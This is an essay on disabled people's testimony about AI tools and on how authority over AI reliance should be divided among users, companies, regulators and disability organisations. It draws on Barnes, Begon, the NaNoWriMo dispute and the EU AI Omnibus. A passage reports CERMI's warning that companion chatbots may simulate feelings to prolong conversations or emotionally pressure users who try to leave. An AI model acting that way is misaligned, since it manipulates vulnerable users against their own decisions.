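Campbell and Stramondo's review of *The Minority Body* sets out Elizabeth Barnes's three replies to the charge that disabled people's contentment is sour grapes. First, the charge proves too much, because men can't become pregnant, yet nobody dismisses their contentment with being male in the same way. Second, it assumes that disabled people are badly off, which is the point in dispute. Third, it is often what Miranda Fricker calls a testimonial injustice against them.

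A listener commits testimonial injustice when prejudice leads him to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, repeats Fricker's example of police officers who don't believe a person because he is black. Besides any other harm they do, the officers wrong him as someone who knows things. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes says that dismissing disabled people's testimony as adaptive preference or as a bias towards the familiar is the same injustice. A company would commit it too if it believed an accountant who said her chatbot helps her but treated the same statement from the man with ADHD as a symptom.

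Campbell and Stramondo admire the book, but they worry that the second reply also applies to Barnes. If critics may not assume that disabled people are badly off, Barnes may not assume otherwise, and then disabled people's testimony might not be evidence for either side.

Marsh thinks the weight of testimony depends on what the person is claiming. It is strongest when she says that she values her life as a disabled person. It is weaker when she says that she would be no better off without the disability, because she may never have lived without it, and weakest when she speaks for disabled people in general. They don't all agree. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a brittle-bone disorder and insists that "the disorder itself is not good", whatever wisdom comes of living with it. He also cites a study in which 58% of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely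 paralysed, did not want doctors to resuscitate them after a cardiac arrest. (People who enjoy their lives sometimes refuse resuscitation too.)

By Marsh's reasoning, the blind woman is the best authority on whether her app is worth having. She is a weaker authority on whether a rival app she has never tried would serve her better, and on whether blind people in general benefit from such apps.

Barnes's argument also gives more reason to trust the woman's contentment with being blind than her contentment with the company. As Begon explains, Barnes trusts preferences that come from facts about the person herself and allows more suspicion of those that come from other people's unjust treatment. The woman's contentment with the company could be of the second kind, because other people set the terms on which it supplies the app.

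### What a contented user is owed

Begon's own proposal is the most useful one here for people who write rules. She points out that a preference can be a poor guide to a person's interests without being a poor guide to what other people owe her, and vice versa. The fox would be better off if he wanted the grapes and reached them, but nobody owes him grapes. The reverse may have been true of some of the widows. A widow who went hungry to feed her children might have chosen sensibly, given what she cared about and who would look after her later. But her satisfaction didn't show that she was entitled to less medical care than a man.

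Suppose the blind woman lets the app company share her letters with advertisers because she would otherwise have to wait for her friend. She may be right to use the app, and nobody should stop her or call her irrational. But a regulator can learn very little from her consent about whether the law should let the company demand such terms.

Begon decides whose satisfaction to discount by asking whether people have had the opportunity they say they can do without. A monk who gave up material comforts had a choice, while a woman in a patriarchal society may never have had one. Begon also thinks that some conditions, such as chronic pain and severe paralysis, remove important opportunities whatever society does. Her rule could therefore discount what some severely disabled people say about what matters in life, which Barnes would presumably resist. But the rule applies only to claims that an opportunity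 is unimportant, so it gives no reason to discount the demand of a woman who types with her eyes and wants faster speech.

### Relatives, clinicians, companies and governments

Relatives and clinicians can see things that no transcript contains, such as whether a man has begun to eat regularly or stopped answering his phone. But they also tend to judge reliance by how much they see someone use the tool. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand AI dependence, bystanders mentioned how often people brought up a chatbot and complained of those who "will use AI for every question they have". Judged by frequency, a blind person who uses one app for letters, recipes and bus numbers looks worse off than a man who is losing his savings but asks a chatbot how to invest them only once a week.

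Relatives may also gain or lose from the answer. A sister may approve of the chatbot too readily because she is tired of phoning at nine, or distrust it too much because she liked being needed. Clinicians have a stake too, since, as Oliver noticed about professionals generally, they earn their living from people who need them.

The company knows its system best and can act immediately. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, and that its designers bear some responsibility for the preferences people form while using it. That is a good reason to hold companies to account for their designs, but a weaker one for letting them correct users' preferences. The paper notes that health services deliberately try to change people's wish to smoke, but those services don't sell cigarettes. An AI company, by contrast, may earn more when a user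 stays, or save money by retiring a model she depends on. It also has to judge strangers from their messages, and bringing in clinicians, as OpenAI did, does not give it the experience of living with the tool.

A legislature can bind every company at once, give users a remedy and answer to voters for the result. But because its rules must suit millions of people, it tends to measure what is easy to count, such as hours of use, and so misclassifies slow typists as heavy users. Governments also have a financial interest in the decision. A council that pays for home care saves money if an official decides that an app will do instead, and ministers want AI companies to invest.

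The European Disability Forum represents disabled people's organisations across Europe. Its webinar announcement, *The AI Act in 2026* (2026), describes a political trend of weakening protections "in favour of business interests". Its main example of this trend is the AI Omnibus, a law amending the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus in June 2026, according to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*.

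In *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* (2026), the Forum explains that equality bodies can no longer ask companies directly for documents about high-risk systems and must go through market surveillance authorities. Most rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including ones that screen job applicants or decide on benefits, won't apply until December 2027. The lawmakers called this simplification, and some companies may have needed the time, but disabled applicants whom these systems reject have to wait for the protection.

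### "Nothing about us without us"

Disabled people's organisations claim a place in these decisions under the slogan "nothing about us without us". The European Disability Forum's letter *Commissioner Lahbib keep up the momentum on disability rights* (2024) calls it the movement's motto. The slogan means that disabled people should help make the decisions, not just comment on them.

Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022), in *Definition drives design*, explain why it matters whether developers work with disabled people from the start or only ask them for outside feedback. Developers often do the latter, and may treat any disabled person as able to speak for the rest. But designers make some of the most important choices, including what counts as relevant, before anyone asks a disabled person to comment on the results. For example, an AI tool for assessing benefit claims will check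 for diagnoses and impairments if its designers adopt the medical model of disability, and for barriers in the claimant's surroundings if they adopt the social model.

A scale for reliance also depends on who helps write it. If a blind user had helped write the dependence scale in *Who's in Charge?*, its lowest level might have been based on whether a person could get equivalent help when the AI was down, rather than whether she could manage without it.

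The organisations have interests too. In their 2024 letter, they ask the Commission for adequate funding, so they need money from an authority they ought to criticise. The European Disability Forum's *Disability Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)* names the European Fund for Artificial Intelligence and Society as the funder of its AI project. According to the Forum's *Building inclusive AI* (2026), the Forum's president took part in a conference in Riga that Google supported. Attending a conference is no evidence of influence, and every watchdog needs funding, but groups that audit companies should publish who funds them.

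A more common mistake is for the organisation to speak for people who disagree with it or whom it has overlooked, as Kittay thought the movement had overlooked people like her daughter.

### The NaNoWriMo dispute

Organisations that disabled people don't run can also speak in their name. On 2 September 2024, National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo), a nonprofit that grew out of a group challenge to write 50,000 words in a month, announced that it would not condemn any particular approach to writing, including the use of AI (The Washington Times, 2024). In a statement quoted by 404 Media, it said that categorical condemnation of AI "has classist and ableist undertones", partly because not all brains have the same abilities.

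Disabled writers were among those who objected. Literary Hub's *NaNoWriMo defends writing with AI and pisses off the whole internet* noted how many there were, and suggested that the organisation had used the word "ableist" to head off criticism of its partnership with an AI company. According to The Decoder's *NaNoWriMo faces backlash after suggesting anti-AI attitudes are classist and ableist*, the company was ProWritingAid, a sponsor that had recently added AI features.

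The novelist Daniel José Older resigned from NaNoWriMo's writers board. In *NaNoWriMo Organizers Said It Was Classist and Ableist to Condemn AI*, May, a neurodivergent woman who had volunteered for ten years, called it "disgusting" to suggest that poor and disabled writers should use AI to write well. NaNoWriMo then acknowledged "bad actors" in AI but kept its position.

NaNoWriMo had a defensible point but argued for it badly. A contest that banned every use of AI would shut out some writers, such as a woman who dictates to software that tidies up her sentences. In *How to shape newsroom AI policies to accommodate journalists with disabilities*, Schwartz (2026) makes a narrower case about journalists who may need assistive tools to do their jobs, and asks editors to review and approve those tools. NaNoWriMo instead seemed to imply that disabled people as a group needed AI to write well,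 and its sponsor stood to gain if they believed it.

Testimonial injustice against disabled people usually involves discounting what they say. NaNoWriMo instead attributed views to them that they hadn't expressed, which can also make it harder for others to hear them. But its critics couldn't speak for every disabled writer either, and some autistic people are grateful for ChatGPT's help with writing. This disagreement matters little for whether to permit AI, because writers who hate it don't have to use it. It matters more for what AI companies owe the writers whose books they use for training, since one writer's choice to accept a deal may weaken another's position.

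### What the organisations ask for

A small 2024 study by the European Network on Independent Living (ENIL) found that participants widely used AI and were sceptical about privacy policies, cookie prompts and how much data tools collect. ENIL called for disabled people to have a larger role in developing, deploying and governing AI. It also said that AI could be beneficial in reducing "human intermediaries", which fits the wish for privacy but not the hope that technology will bring people together.

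CERMI, a Spanish committee that represents disabled people, took a more detailed position at a meeting of the EU's advisory forum on AI in November 2026. It accepts that AI agents can serve as assistive technology, according to Discapnet's *El CERMI pide a la Unión Europea una inteligencia artificial accesible* (2026). It wants users to have accessible tools for controlling what an agent does in their name. Where automated decisions affect their rights, it asks for explanations they can understand, a way to complain and real human supervision.

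CERMI worries about emotional dependence on companion chatbots. It warns that a chatbot may simulate feelings to prolong a conversation or put emotional pressure on someone who tries to end it, and that a company may charge users to keep an artificial relationship going. CERMI wants safeguards to change how these systems work, without restricting disabled people's access or limiting their legal capacity. This is close to the distinction between dependence and capture, because CERMI objects to what the provider does with a user's attachment.

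Discapnet's *El CERMI reclama una inteligencia artificial accesible* (2026) describes CERMI's manifesto for 3 December, the international day of disabled people. The manifesto says that AI should be affordable and must not replace human support or benefits. It also calls for families to take part in decisions about technology, which is in tension with the disability movement's long experience of relatives who speak over disabled people.

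In the United States, DREDF, a civil rights centre directed by disabled people and parents of disabled children, wants states to keep their power to regulate AI and Congress to pass an AI Civil Rights Act. Like the European Disability Forum, it concentrates on discrimination and opaque systems. These organisations mostly want to limit what companies and public authorities may do to disabled people, and say less about how much anyone should use AI. A disabled user may also want stricter or looser rules than the organisations that lobby for her, since their statements aren't polls of their members.

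### Dividing the authority

No single party should make all these decisions, but each is well placed to make some of them:

| Decision | Who should make it | Who else should take part |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person goes on relying on a tool for her own purposes | She does | Relatives, clinicians and the chatbot can ask questions and give warnings |
| What terms and designs a provider may use | Legislators and regulators | Users and their organisations can propose rules, complain and sue |
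| What a scale or detector counts as harmful reliance | The company or researchers, with disabled people as paid co-writers | Independent auditors, some of them disabled, publish the error rates |
| How much unaided skill a job requires | The profession or employer | Patients, clients and disabled workers |

Begon's distinction justifies separating the first two decisions. The blind woman can decide whether to keep the app, but her approval doesn't settle whether the company may let a lender pay to have its letters read first. She has less authority over that decision than "relational sovereignty" would give her, because the same terms apply to other users.

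An audit of a detector can be small and unintrusive. Suppose 400 people who use a chatbot as assistive technology let auditors run the company's detector on their conversations and interview everyone it flags. If it wrongly flags 20 of them, the true rate of wrongful flags among similar users is probably between 3% and 8%. If the rate for everyone else is 1%, the audit would show that the detector wrongly flags assistive users more often. The company wouldn't have to record which of its other users are disabled. This would ease one of the European Disability Forum's concerns about the Omnibus, which lets developers process health and disability data without consent in order to detect bias. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the auditors would also have to recruit people who don't belong to any organisation.

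A user's choices can't be fully separated from a provider's conduct, because banning a design also removes an option for users. A lonely woman may enjoy a chatbot that says it missed her, and a strict version of CERMI's proposal could take that away. A better rule would let her ask for affection but bar the chatbot from pleading with her when she closes the app, since that works against a decision she has just made.

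Rules can also make a tool more expensive or stop a small firm from launching it. Disabled people should have a say in how strict the rules are because they will be harmed if the rules are too strict or too lax.

Companies could easily abuse the co-writers' role by using their names and ignoring their advice. To prevent this, co-writers would need to see the data and be free to publish their disagreements. The company should also expect co-writers to disagree with one another, as NaNoWriMo's critics and defenders did. If half the autistic reviewers find a check-in message kind and the other half find it infantilising, averaging their scores will produce a message that suits neither. Letting each user turn the message off would work better.

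### Children, crises and uncertain wishes

A child can't have an adult's authority over her own reliance, because she may be giving up skills whose use she doesn't yet understand. A ten-year-old who is happy for a chatbot to do her fractions doesn't know that she will need them for algebra. Her parents and teachers can reasonably make her try first, unless her impairment makes trying pointless. But adults should not be able to confiscate a child's speech device as a punishment, because she needs it to object. As a child gets older, her own view should count for more. A blind sixteen-year-old who uses an app to read letters from a clinic may have good reason to keep them from her parents.

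In a crisis, a company has reason to interfere because the person is in danger, which has little to do with how much he relies on its chatbot. If a man tells a chatbot that he is about to kill himself, the company should try to connect him with a person who can help, even if he has never used the chatbot before. But if it then restricts his account for months, it is judging how he runs his life, and he may need the chatbot the next morning to find his way to an appointment.

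People whose crises recur can settle some of this in advance. While she is well, a woman with bipolar disorder might tell her chatbot to stop helping with large purchases if she starts writing to it all night, and to suggest that she ring her brother. During an episode she may tell it to help anyway, and the plan works only if the chatbot follows the earlier instruction. Both instructions are hers, so following the earlier one doesn't hand the decision to anyone else. But the chatbot could mistake a busy week for an episode, so the plan should cover only things that can wait a day or two.

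The division of authority helps least when nobody knows what the user wants. Suppose a care home gives a tablet to a man who doesn't speak, and the tablet turns his glances into sentences, including "I like using this." As with facilitated communication, those sentences aren't evidence that he approves. Under supported decision-making, someone who knows him would help interpret his wishes. But the people who know him may be biased, since the home saves on staff if he keeps the tablet, and his mother may badly want to believe that she is hearing him talk.

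Someone with no stake in the answer could put the tablet and a picture board within his reach on several days and record which one he turns to. They could also show him something in private and check whether it comes up in the tablet's messages. If he keeps turning away from the tablet, the home should treat that as a refusal, even if the tablet still produces sentences saying he is content.
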